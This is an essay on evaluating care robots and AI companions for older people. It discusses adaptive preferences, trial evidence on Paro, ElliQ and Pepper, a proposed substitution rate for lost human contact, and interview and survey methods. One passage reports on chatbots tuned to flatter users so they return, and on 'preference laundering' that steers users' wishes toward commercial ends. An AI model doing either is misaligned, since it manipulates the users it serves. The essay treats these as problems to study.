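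### Testing for adaptation

The simplest test is to ask people what they want before an AI system is deployed, and to ask again later in the same words. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants whose users' preferences change, comes with a dataset that could serve as a model for this test. The dataset tracks the same people's everyday preferences before and after life events, with 83,024 ratings and the participants' written explanations of what had changed. Such explanations are worth collecting because a woman who tired of her visitors could give the same rating as one who gave up hoping they would come.

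It would also help to record how strongly people hold a preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises decades of psychology research on how choosing changes what people want. After a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. This research supports the idea that people come to prefer what they have, but it is only indirect evidence about someone who had no choice, because it concerns options people picked themselves.

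If the woman wanted weekly visits before the robot came but no longer does, the cause may be illness or a quarrel rather than the robot. If she did not want them before either, the robot probably did not cause her indifference, but she may have adapted to being lonely in the years before it arrived.

In the restored-option test, a provider offers her the regular human visits she was missing, lets her keep the robot, and watches what she does. The offer has to be credible to her, such as the same visitor every Tuesday for three months, at no cost to her and with no effect on her other care. Baber notes that people with long experience of disappointment may reasonably hesitate when promised something better, so an early refusal is weak evidence of what she prefers.

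If she takes up the visits and wants them to continue, her contentment without them was a poor guide to what she wanted, at least by the end of the trial. That is a good reason to provide visits, but it does not show that the robot harmed her, and she may want both. If she tries the visits and still prefers to be alone with the robot, a desire theorist has little reason left to call her worse off. An objective-list theorist could still call her worse off, and could cite the Stockholm hostages, who also refused what others thought was good for them. Habit may also explain some of her preference for the robot, as it may for people who decline to leave an experience machine.

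In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a short conversation. Most participants chose the AI. Among them, those assigned a person enjoyed the conversation less than those assigned the AI, but were more likely to choose a person next time. People who talked to a stranger also found human listeners less judgmental than they had expected. Some of the preference for AI therefore seems to have come from overestimating how judgmental other people would be, which satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed.

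Researchers can also compare people who have alternatives with people who do not. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that follows Britons born in 1970. Even among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. If people with busy social lives like a robot as much as isolated people do, isolation probably does not explain its appeal. If only isolated people like it, they may have adapted, but the robot may also be more useful to them, just as glasses are more useful to people with poor eyesight. A provider that can afford visits for only half of its clients could choose who gets them at random, then check whether the robot matters less to those clients.

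None of these tests would show how common adaptation is among AI users. In development studies, where researchers have looked for adaptation the longest, David Clark found in 2009 that the evidence gave the idea only limited support.

### When the product shapes the preference

A company that sells a chatbot can influence what its users want, and it benefits if they come to want the chatbot more. This differs from the fable of the fox and the grapes, in which nobody put the grapes out of reach to change the fox's tastes.

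Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal matters. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Among people randomly assigned to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 percent. Neither share changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. Personal conversation with the chatbot therefore probably caused the shift, although the researchers did not record whether anyone actually confided less in friends.

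This need not be a bad thing. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so users in the longer study may have changed their preferences simply because they learned it was better than they thought. Colburn's idea of covert influence helps to separate this kind of learning from manipulation. If a company has tuned its chatbot to agree with users so that they come back, and users would want it less if they knew, their preference doesn't come only from learning about its quality. A disclosure test could check this by telling users about the tuning and measuring whether they want the chatbot less.

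But even a user's considered approval may not be independent of the system. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations caused a lasting shift in people's moral values in a particular direction. A user deciding whether she approves of her attachment to a chatbot may therefore be relying on values that the chatbot helped to form.

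*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually moves users' wishes towards its own commercial or political ends while appearing to serve those wishes. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that people's choices are weak evidence of their welfare if the system that satisfies their wants also helped to create or narrow those wants. This is the same circularity Elster described, though here someone may also profit from it.

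Evaluators cannot reasonably demand that a chatbot leave its users' preferences unchanged. Kanwal and Tran point out that any tool people use for long will affect what they want, and that schools and health campaigns change preferences on purpose. They propose judging the influence by whether users would endorse the change on reflection and whether the change rests on accurate beliefs. To do that, an evaluator needs to know what users wanted before they started using the chatbot, which a company can record when they sign up.

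### Doubting a preference without overriding it

A contented user may find this paternalistic, because an expert is telling her that she only thinks she wants what she says she wants. One answer is that an evaluator can doubt a preference without overriding it. An evaluator who suspects that the woman has adapted can offer her a visitor, and would overrule her only by taking away the robot. Capability theorists mostly accept this limit, since they want to secure opportunities and think that forcing people to use them is self-defeating or an unacceptable violation of autonomy.

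Doubting a user's satisfaction can still be disrespectful, however. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes two kinds of respect that people are owed. We show the first by letting them live according to their own convictions, and the second by recognising that those convictions have value, even when they conflict with an official list of goods. A care service that lets the woman keep her robot but records her fondness for it as a symptom shows her only the first kind of respect.

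Often an evaluator can believe that she is content and still refuse to accept her contentment as a reason for cutting visits, because what the council owes her does not depend on how little she has learned to live with. If he suspects that she has adapted, he can tell her so and ask what she thinks. Khader recommends that outsiders work out with the people concerned how a preference affects their lives and what, if anything, they want to change.

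Evaluators should also be just as ready to doubt preferences they share as those they don't. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who had asked for a human but got an AI came away thinking better of the AI's support. A man who says he could never confide in a machine may therefore be as poorly informed as a woman who says she has no use for visitors. Khader admits that her approach has difficulty with people who have considered the alternatives and still do not want to flourish as others understand it. Evidence that such a person has adapted does not settle whether anyone may act against her stated wishes.

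## What have trials of care robots measured, and what did they leave out?

A woman may seem content with her care robot only because she has adapted to it. To investigate this, an evaluator needs to know what the robot has changed in her life. Most of the dozens of randomized trials of care robots measured mood, symptoms and behaviour. Those measures would be nearly enough if only how people feel mattered, but the trials' results rarely show whether people lost human company or came to believe something false.

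### The robot seal and the same seal switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes what was then the largest trial of Paro, the furry robot seal, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. In nine homes, residents had Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten others, they had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and in the remaining nine they had usual care. Research assistants handed over the seal, left the resident alone with it, and came back to collect it. The researchers randomized whole homes rather than individuals because residents of the same home might have encountered each other's seals.

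Trained coders watched videos of the residents and timed how long each one looked pleased, angry or agitated, a method that does not depend on what residents can remember. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about agitation. The table gives effect sizes after ten weeks as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

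| Outcome | Paro compared with the switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable |
| Talking while engaged with the seal | 0.29 more | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 more |
| Agitation, from video | No clear difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation, from staff questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

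Paro held residents' attention better than a soft toy did, but it did not make them noticeably happier. Residents showed more pleasure with Paro than with the toy in the first week (effect size 0.59), but that advantage was no longer clear by the fifth week. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that care homes should not use Paro to replace staff time.

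The comparison also bears on deception. A resident who thinks the seal is alive probably does so partly because it moves and cries. Yet residents seem to have got about as much comfort from a seal that did neither, which fits Sorell and Draper's view that a familiar cuddly toy can make someone feel less alone without seeming alive. A home that worries about deceiving its residents could therefore choose the toy and give up little. Some residents may still think the toy is alive, though, and the researchers did not measure what residents believed.

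In the videos, residents with Paro also showed more anger than residents receiving usual care in the first and fifth weeks. The anger came from a small group, who were upset because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or someone had taken it away. It was not directed at the seal itself. A survey asking whether residents liked Paro could easily have missed this harm.

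### What the pooled results show

The most recent large meta-analysis is by Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*. It covers 34 randomized trials with 2,476 participants, including children as well as older people. Kim and Jeon tested for effects on seven kinds of outcome and found a statistically significant effect only on neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety, delusions and apathy in people with dementia. The effect size was 0.44, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.84. This result is fragile, because it depends on six trials and loses significance if any one of five of them is left out. The estimates for agitation (0.32), depression (0.20) and quality of life (0.15) also favoured robots, but all were compatible with no effect.

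Kim and Jeon also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect would fall in a new setting. For neuropsychiatric symptoms the interval ran from −0.42 to 1.30, so a care home that buys a robot cannot count on even this benefit. Half the trials analysed about 62 people or fewer, too few to detect a small benefit reliably, so these results don't show that robots are useless.

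Kim and Jeon sensibly recommend that robots add to human care rather than replace it. Their results cannot show whether robots replace human care, however, because human contact was not among the seven outcomes. Only two of the 34 trials took place in people's own homes or communities, where a robot might affect visits from family and friends.

Some earlier results on "social interaction" may not fill this gap. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews, lists a pooled analysis of 14 studies in which robots improved social interaction by 0.49. The researchers measured this with scales that coded facial, physical and verbal engagement. If a scale of this kind counts engagement with the robot, as Moyle and colleagues' coding did, a resident who talks only to the robot can score well. The scale would then be a poor measure of human company, a problem known as poor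 construct validity.

Most trials are also too short to detect whether robots displace human contact. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, includes eight studies lasting two to twelve weeks that measured depression or loneliness. A son may take longer than that to get used to the idea that his mother has company and stop visiting.

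### A trial that counted human contacts

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran a trial in people's homes and did ask about human contact. They recruited 73 people in and around Tokyo who were at least 65, lived alone and felt lonely. They assigned half to have a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the rest got no robot until the trial ended. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 points without it. The 3.1-point difference was statistically significant but modest. The researchers had planned the trial around the 7-point difference found in an earlier trial of Paro.

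Participants also reported how often they met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives. Both groups averaged about 37 contacts a month at the start and end of the trial. The estimated effect of the robot was 0.1 contacts a month, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 7.8, so the robot could have reduced contacts by a fifth without the trial detecting it. Still, this is better evidence on whether robots displace human contact than most trials provide.

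The BOCCO emo trial is an imperfect test of a machine's company, however, because people wrote most of what the robot said. Participants left voice messages, and trained operators wrote replies around the clock for the robot to speak aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. Murayama and Takase expect their findings to apply to automated robots too, but some participants valued the conversations because the exchanges felt human. The trial may have shown that lonely people benefit from having someone to talk to at any hour, even through a robot.

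Murayama and Takase (2026) later analyzed the same trial in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* and found that loneliness fell more among people who started with less human contact. If the robot caused this, the people it helped most were those with the fewest visits to lose. But the analysis pooled all participants' results from their time with the robot and had no comparison group, so Murayama and Takase do not attribute the pattern to the robot.

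Results for automated robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. The researchers who ran the study reported significant effects on social isolation, loneliness and depression. In a study of another robot, Hyodol, loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but the declines were not statistically significant.

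Researchers have only begun to test robots that use language models, and they have mostly studied how well the robots work and whether people accept them. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) evaluated both qualities in a Paris geriatric hospital. The same team's follow-up, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (2025), compared two waves of testing on performance, engagement and users' perceptions. Research on these robots does not routinely measure users' contact with other people, even though a robot that converses well is more likely than one that coos to take the place of a visitor.

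### The 95 percent figure from New York

A much more dramatic result comes from ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot with a screen, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023) is a joint announcement by the New York State Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics, so the company was helping to report on its own product. *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (ICAA, 2023) describes a year-long pilot with more than 800 people and refers to unpublished data. A month later, Fortune (2023) reported that somewhat more than 300 of a planned 834 people had received the robot.

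According to Tilacum's *AI Companions and Elder Loneliness*, the "95% reduction" in loneliness is based on users' own reports, with no control group or standard loneliness scale. It could mean either that loneliness scores fell by 95 percent, which would be astonishing compared with the Tokyo result, or that 95 percent of users said they felt less lonely, perhaps only slightly.

The lack of a control group matters because loneliness can ease by itself. One user, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November, told Fortune she wondered whether she could have got through the months since without ElliQ. ElliQ may have helped, but grief often eases over such a period anyway. The benefit was clearer when she fell, because ElliQ heard her call out and got her help by phoning her neighbour and then her daughter.

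Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) also reports that users engaged with ElliQ more than 30 times a day. An evaluator would expect such heavy use both from people who had no other company and from people who had begun to turn company down. The second possibility is serious because, according to a researcher quoted by WAMC (2023), the lonelier people are, the less likely they are to want to talk to others. ElliQ's co-founder, Dor Skuler, acknowledges that the robot is not for everyone and could have unhealthy consequences in the wrong hands. To find out whether it had such consequences in New York, the state would have needed to track how much contact users had with other people.

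### An attempt to measure deception and attachment

Few researchers have tried to measure the harms that the ethics literature describes. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) did so in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, using Pepper, a humanoid robot, in two English retirement villages. Over four weeks, Pepper gave residents eight short talks about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Seventeen people took part, and the analysis covers fourteen of them, aged 61 to 90.

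Ten of the fourteen people met an "emotive" Pepper in four sessions and a neutral one in the other four, in varying order. The emotive Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch when the content was happy, and lowered its head when the content was sad. The remaining four people, the control group, met only the neutral version.

Van Maris and colleagues say that emotional deception can occur when a user believes that a robot really has the emotions it displays. Participants rated the robot on 13 scales, including trust, perceived intelligence and social presence (roughly, how much it seems like a social being), but the researchers did not directly score whether participants believed its emotions were real. They reasoned that higher ratings for an emotive robot might indicate that its behaviour had deceived people.

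The ten people who met both versions rated Pepper higher on social presence than the control group did (p = 0.046). But their ratings did not differ significantly between the emotive and neutral sessions, whereas a difference would be expected if the displayed emotions were deceiving people. With 13 scales, a single result just under the usual threshold of 0.05 could easily be chance.

The larger problem is construct validity. A woman who finds Pepper lively and sociable would score as somewhat deceived even if she knew that it feels nothing. Someone else might believe that Pepper is sad and still rate it as unintelligent and hard to trust. It would have been simpler to ask participants whether Pepper was really happy when it sounded happy.

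At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said it had, but found this acceptable because a robot without emotions would have been unpleasant to deal with. Most of the others said they thought of it as a machine. This resembles a disclosure test, and the answers are some evidence that these participants did not mind. But "Was it deceptive?" is a poor question for finding people who have been fooled, because anyone who answers yes has already seen through the deception.

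Van Maris and colleagues measured attachment by adapting a questionnaire about people's attachment to objects they own. Participants rated nine statements, such as "I have feelings for Pepper", from 1 to 5, and each person's score was the average of their ratings. Five people scored low, seven medium and two high. Attachment did not grow over the sessions, although the researchers had expected it to. The two high scorers, who had both met the emotive robot, were already strongly attached after four sessions and remained so.

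The interviews do not fit these scores well. Four people said they would miss Pepper (the paper elsewhere gives 36 percent, which would be five), and two of them had scored low on attachment. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that they would miss the social occasion and the novelty rather than the robot. If so, the low scores may be accurate, but the sample is too small to tell.

These results give little reason to think that a lecturing robot deceives healthy older people or makes most of them attached to it. They are much less informative about the 84-year-old woman who lives alone. The researchers deliberately kept the deception mild, the conversations were impersonal, and 13 of the participants had a partner and said they were not lonely.

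### What seven months in a care home revealed

In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, the ethnographer James Wright describes spending seven months in a Japanese care home, where he studied the staff as well as the residents. He watched how people gave care before the robots arrived, while the home tried out Paro, Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug, and after the robots were gone.

The robots were supposed to save work but created more of it. Wright writes that they "themselves required care", in a passage from his book that appears in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up, watch them in use, put them away, and repeatedly explain them to residents. According to Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, social tasks gave way to new tasks in which carers interacted more with the robots than with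 the people they were caring for. Hundt's (2024) review of the book, *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, adds that the robots undermined the most meaningful moments of the work.

The philosophers' examples mostly overlook this route to substituted presence, which doesn't require residents to prefer a robot to a person or managers to cut a post. Residents may enjoy Pepper's exercise class while the carer who used to lead it, and chat as she went, stands at the side making sure that Pepper works. The staffing records would look the same as before.

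Moyle and colleagues could not have observed this, because their research assistants delivered and collected the seals. In a home that bought Paro, carers would have to do that job. Two trials of the same robot could therefore differ in how much human contact residents lose, depending on who looks after it.

Wright studied one care home and had no similar home to compare it with, and newer robots may need less looking after. His fieldwork shows how a robot can take up time that carers would otherwise spend with residents, but not how often this happens or how many minutes are lost. A trial could measure the lost time if its researchers knew to look for it.

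### Beliefs, refusals and hours of company

Trials seldom record what residents believe about a robot. Researchers could often find out by asking residents whether the robot is alive, whether it knows who they are, and whether it minds being left alone. People with severe dementia may not be able to answer, but an observer can note whether they try to feed the robot or give up their chair for it.

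Refusals are often hard to find in the results, even though pushing a robot away may be the clearest opinion that someone who cannot fill in a questionnaire can give. Of the 157 residents Moyle and colleagues enrolled for Paro, a robotic seal, 13 refused or were unavailable before the sessions began, but the researchers do not report how many refused. They asked for each resident's spoken assent at every session. Residents had an average of 25.8 sessions out of a possible 30, but the researchers do not report how many of the missed sessions were refusals.

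Refusals also affect whose satisfaction a trial measures. Van Maris and colleagues had trouble finding participants and suggest that future researchers ask whether the robot was the reason. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review, describes one study in which 62 percent of people with dementia found the robots useful but only 29 percent said they would use one if they owned it. In another, 80 percent used a robot pet, but 35 percent of caregivers had been reminding them to. The 80 percent figure alone would overstate how many people chose to use the pet unprompted.

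Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, points out that nobody has followed up on the ethical consequences of robot projects after they ended, and that researchers have written little about changes in families and friendships.

The most important omission for the claim that robots displace human company is the number of hours patients spend with other people. Some trials compare a robot with a person. In *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) gave 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, and 42 others two sessions with a research assistant, and measured pain and agitation. This design can show whether Paro calms patients as well as a visitor does, but not whether a ward that owns one sends fewer visitors.

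### A substitution rate

An evaluator could express displacement as the human company people lose for each hour they spend with a machine:

Substitution rate = (fall in weekly human contact with the machine − fall among controls) ÷ weekly hours with the machine

Suppose researchers give robots to a randomly chosen half of a group of older people, and everyone in the group keeps a diary of visits and calls.

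| Weekly hours of human company | Before | Six months later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given a robot | 10.0 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Controls | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The controls lost half an hour a week for ordinary reasons, such as friends falling ill, so the robot accounts for 1.4 of the 1.9 hours. If people spend an average of 7 hours a week with it, the rate is 1.4 ÷ 7 = 0.2, which means that they lose 12 minutes of human company for each hour with the robot. A rate of 0 would mean that the robot has no effect on time with other people, and a negative rate would mean that it increases that time. The 7 hours must be an average over everyone who was given a robot, including those who never switched it on, because the 1.4 hours is an average over the same people.

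The rate can be higher than 1. If a son gives up a weekly two-hour visit because his mother has a robot, and she uses it for one hour a week, her rate is 2. Evaluators should report the hours lost as well as the rate, because a robot that people barely use can have a high rate even if they have lost very few hours.

Estimating the rate well would take a large trial. Murayama and Takase counted contacts rather than hours, but if each contact lasted an hour, their results would be compatible with a loss of about 1.75 hours a week, which is more than in the invented example. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many people, or roughly 270. In care homes, researchers should randomize whole homes, as Moyle and colleagues did, because a carer who is busy with one resident's robot may have less time for everyone else. They should also count only the time staff spend with residents,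 not time spent tending the robot.

An average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. If 50 people have robots, an average loss of 1.4 hours of human contact a week could mean that everyone misses one long phone call, or that ten people lose seven hours each and the other forty lose nothing. An hour with a patient friend also counts the same as an hour with a neighbour the person has been trying to avoid. The diaries should therefore record who visited and whether the visit was welcome, so that an evaluator can find the people who lost the most and offer to restore their visits.

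## How can interviews and surveys support an ethical conclusion?

Diaries of visits can show how much company someone loses because of a robot, but not whether the loss is acceptable. One way to find out is to ask people. *Robots Like Me* (Wachsmuth, 2018) reports a 2012 survey of more than 26,000 people in 27 EU countries, in which 60 percent wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and disabled people.

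That majority did not make care robots morally wrong. If it had, an advertising campaign that changed enough minds would have made them right. Acceptance does not make a robot right either. People may accept one because they misunderstand what it does, expect nothing better, or will not have to live with it themselves.

An evaluator can't ignore what people say in interviews and surveys. Whether a robot in the bathroom humiliates a woman depends partly on how she feels about it, and a philosopher who has never needed help in the shower may guess wrongly. Researchers in empirical bioethics try to combine such evidence with moral argument.

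### Three ways of using people's answers

In reflective equilibrium, a researcher adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they cohere. The "wide" version, which the philosopher Norman Daniels described in 1979, also includes relevant facts and theories. Suppose an evaluator starts from the principle that care from a person is always better than care from a machine, then interviews a man who would rather have a machine wash him. She can drop the principle, limit it to certain kinds of care, or look for a reason to discount his view, such as that he has only had rough carers. She then checks her choice against other cases and her beliefs about dignity and welfare, and revises again if they conflict. The method does not settle which belief should give way, so two careful researchers could start from the same interviews and reach coherent but opposite conclusions.

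Other researchers want the people affected to do the moral reasoning together. A facilitator might invite residents, relatives and carers to discuss a real case, such as whether to give a robot to a resident who keeps asking for her dead husband. The participants explain what they would do and why, question each other, agree on something to try, and meet again to discuss how it went. This lets residents correct a researcher who has misunderstood them. But the agreement may leave out some residents' views, because a resident may not want to contradict the carer who will be dressing her the next morning, and people with severe dementia may be unable to take part.

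Experimental bioethics investigates what causes people's moral judgements. Researchers write short cases that differ in one detail, assign them to participants at random, and compare the answers. If people object to a robot washing a resident, but object just as much when an unfamiliar carer does it, they are probably not objecting to the machine itself. The researchers must then argue whether the detail that changed people's answers ought to matter. De Brigard's reversal of the experience machine similarly gives a reason to discount answers that depend on what people are used to. However, experiments cannot show that a detail is morally irrelevant, and participants are reacting to a few sentences about a fictional person.

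### From 67 interviews to a conclusion about washing

Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, used wide reflective equilibrium to argue that human contact in care is not always better. Their evidence came from interviews, averaging 96 minutes, with 27 older people, 23 professional carers and 17 family carers in German-speaking Switzerland. The interviews covered several technologies. Mihailov and Wangmo selected the passages about Pepper, the humanoid robot, and sorted what people said about human care into Pepper's limitations and its uses.

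Much of what people said about the robot, Pepper, was negative. They called it cold and unnatural, and said it had no feelings and could not form a relationship. They were more willing to let it fetch drinks or do the laundry. But one older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than a series of different carers, because she disliked so many people seeing her in that state. A family carer said that men can feel ashamed when women wash them, even in advanced dementia, and that a male apprentice could not shower a mother-in-law.

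The table sets out the argument that Mihailov and Wangmo build on these remarks.

| Step | What the interviews contribute | What Mihailov and Wangmo add |
|---|---|---|
| Some people feel ashamed when a carer washes them | The woman's account and the family carer's remarks | Earlier research on humiliation in care |
| They would feel less ashamed with a robot | The woman's stated preference and the family carer's guess | Similar statements that Wachsmuth collected |
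| The reason is that robots do not judge | A participant's suggestion | Claims about how readily people judge each other; an experiment in which people told a faceless avatar more than a human-looking one |
| Sparing people this shame protects their dignity | The woman's sense of being vulnerable | An account of dignity that ties it to shame and humiliation |
| Some loss of human contact is acceptable if enough remains | Remarks that relatives matter more than staff | The distinction between less contact and emotional neglect |
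| So human contact is not always better | Nothing further | The inference from the earlier steps |

They also suggest a reason people assume the opposite. "Human" can describe what people are like or praise them for being as they should be, so care from a human being is not always humane. "Father" similarly can mean a biological parent or a man who behaves as a father should.

A small sample can support this modest conclusion, because one real case in which a robot was better, even an unusual one, would refute the claim that human contact is always better. But the interviews don't quite provide one. Pepper is a talking robot 1.2 metres tall and was not built to wash people, so the woman was predicting how she would feel about a machine she had never used. She was also complaining about how many people saw her undressed, which one regular carer might solve. A female carer could shower the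 mother-in-law. These remarks support changing the staff rota at least as well as they support using a robot.

They also don't show how many people share the woman's preference. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* (Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which older people wanted human help with personal care. The same project's national survey had no question about showering.

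Mihailov and Wangmo treat the interviews unevenly. They accept the woman's prediction that she would feel less shame, but describe the complaints about coldness as understandable reactions to a first encounter. One could defend this because she knows from experience what it is like when carers wash her, whereas the others had no experience of Pepper. But her relief at having a robot is as hypothetical as their dislike of one. Mihailov and Wangmo admit that reflective equilibrium has no precise rules for such choices, and that researchers struggle to say how they balanced people's attitudes against principles.

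Mihailov and Wangmo also conclude that robots are unlikely to replace most human carers soon, partly because participants were reluctant to take instructions from a machine. This reason is weak because residents rarely decide what a care home buys. Sparrow expects providers to want to save money, and a provider with that aim may ignore residents' dislike of robots. Their other reason, that care involves too many different tasks to automate like a factory, is better and does not depend on the interviews.

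### A robot with a daughter's voice

The interviewers also asked about a Pepper that spoke like a member of the family. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers. Both papers draw on interviews with the same 67 people, so they are not independent evidence.

Most of the reported reactions were hostile. One older person said that a son's voice should mean the son was there, so that one could respond to him. A family carer did not want their father to mistake the robot for a relative, and thought that "Pepper should be Pepper." But a professional carer described a day when her mother, who had dementia, was raging in the background while staff phoned for help. She could not leave work, and nobody else in the family was available. She said she would have been glad at that moment to send a Pepper with her voice.

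Her case makes the objection more precise, though it does not show that the imitation would have been right. An evaluator who thinks imitating the voice is always wrong has to explain why leaving the mother distressed, or sedating her, would have been better. An evaluator who thinks it was justified that day has to say whether doing it every afternoon would also be justified, when the daughter could have phoned instead.

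Wangmo and colleagues also draw conclusions from what people did not mention. Participants worried about deception by Pepper but not by smartwatches or home sensors, although those devices may contain voice assistants that are easier to mistake for a person because they have no visible body. They worried about privacy with cameras but not with robots. The researchers call these omissions "ethical blind spots." They may be right, but the interviewers had asked about giving Pepper a relative's voice, which would lead almost anyone to think of deception. A fairer test would ask the same question about each device. The researchers can also call an omission a blind spot only if they have already decided that the risk deserves attention, so at this step they are using their own judgment to correct the participants.

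The 2026 follow-up added 49 interviews from French-speaking Switzerland to the original 67, and most people again rejected the imitated voice. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one language region, although the questions were the same both times.

### Judging a robot from a video

The Swiss participants saw pictures of the technologies and a YouTube clip of Pepper. One older person refused even to watch the clip. Another, who used a stairlift and an adjustable bed, recalled refusing all such aids at first and later wishing they had accepted them much earlier.

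Using a robot does not always make people more accepting of it. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, in the national survey discussed below, cite research in which acceptance rose after people had dealt with a robot. But *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* describes a French study of 11 older people whose low opinion of an assistive robot called Kompaï did not change after they used it. They found it easy to use and amusing, but not useful.

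A video can still be enough for some judgements. A woman may not know whether a robot would make her less lonely after a month, but she can know at once that she finds the offer insulting. For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed 16 Australians aged 65 or over who lived alone. They first asked what sort of human company each person liked, then showed videos, each about a minute long, of three robots: ElliQ, a talking tabletop assistant; Vector, a toy-like vehicle; and Biscuit, a furry dog.

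Participants' preferences in robots partly reflected how they felt about company. Beth, who was lonely and used to sit in her front yard hoping someone would stop to chat, liked that ElliQ broke the silence. Stephanie, who was less keen on company, did not want anything like another person in the house. Many participants liked Biscuit, partly because it did not talk or tell them what to do. An average satisfaction score for "companion robots" would hide these differences.

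Interviewees also raised a complaint about dignity that differs from Sparrow and Sparrow's. Some objected to having to act as though a robot had feelings, though nobody objected that it would trick them into thinking it did. Gwen had avoided false politeness all her life and did not want to start pretending with a mechanical dog. Her objection counts against defending companion robots as harmless make-believe, because she objected to the make-believe itself. Stephanie was angry on behalf of older people generally that anyone would think of them this way.

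Coghlan and colleagues point out that someone with Stephanie's view may think robots demean even the people who enjoy them. The interviews are good evidence that some older people hold this view, but they cannot show that it is correct. Beth did not feel demeaned, and she knows as much about being old and alone as Stephanie does. Settling the disagreement would require an argument about what offering someone a robot expresses, perhaps by looking at whether the provider offered Beth anything else. The videos were also promotional or otherwise flattering, so people may have been reacting to how the robots were presented.

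*Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) can help an evaluator find other considerations she has missed. It reviews 248 publications on robots in the care of older people and sorts the arguments into 60 broad categories of hazards and opportunities, with a separate list of unsettled questions. The review is useful as a checklist, but by design it does not weigh the arguments or assess their quality, and an argument that appears in fifty papers may be popular rather than sound. It also leaves open whether deceiving a person with dementia is acceptable when the deception makes them feel better. The search ended in March 2023, so the review misses most discussion of robots that use large language models.

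### What a larger survey adds

Interviews can reveal a reason, and a survey can estimate how many people share it. *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,211 adults, weighted to represent the Swiss population. In the survey, 49.5 percent found robots acceptable for household chores, but only 28.8 percent found them acceptable for listening and talking. At least half of respondents aged 65 or over gave the listening and talking robot the lowest possible rating.

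In a study by Wangmo and colleagues, the best predictor of whether people accepted companion robots was whether they thought a robot would reduce the stress of caregiving. Fear of robots and of losing human care explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in acceptance. They suggest that human care may matter less to people than researchers like to believe. But they entered the fears into their analysis last, after perceived usefulness, so the fears could account only for variation that the earlier factors had not explained. Someone who dreads losing human care may rate a robot as less useful for that reason, and the analysis would then attribute part of the fear's effect to usefulness. A robot can also relieve a tired daughter and leave her mother with two fewer visits a week, so an answer about caregivers' stress is little evidence of whether the mother is worse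 off.

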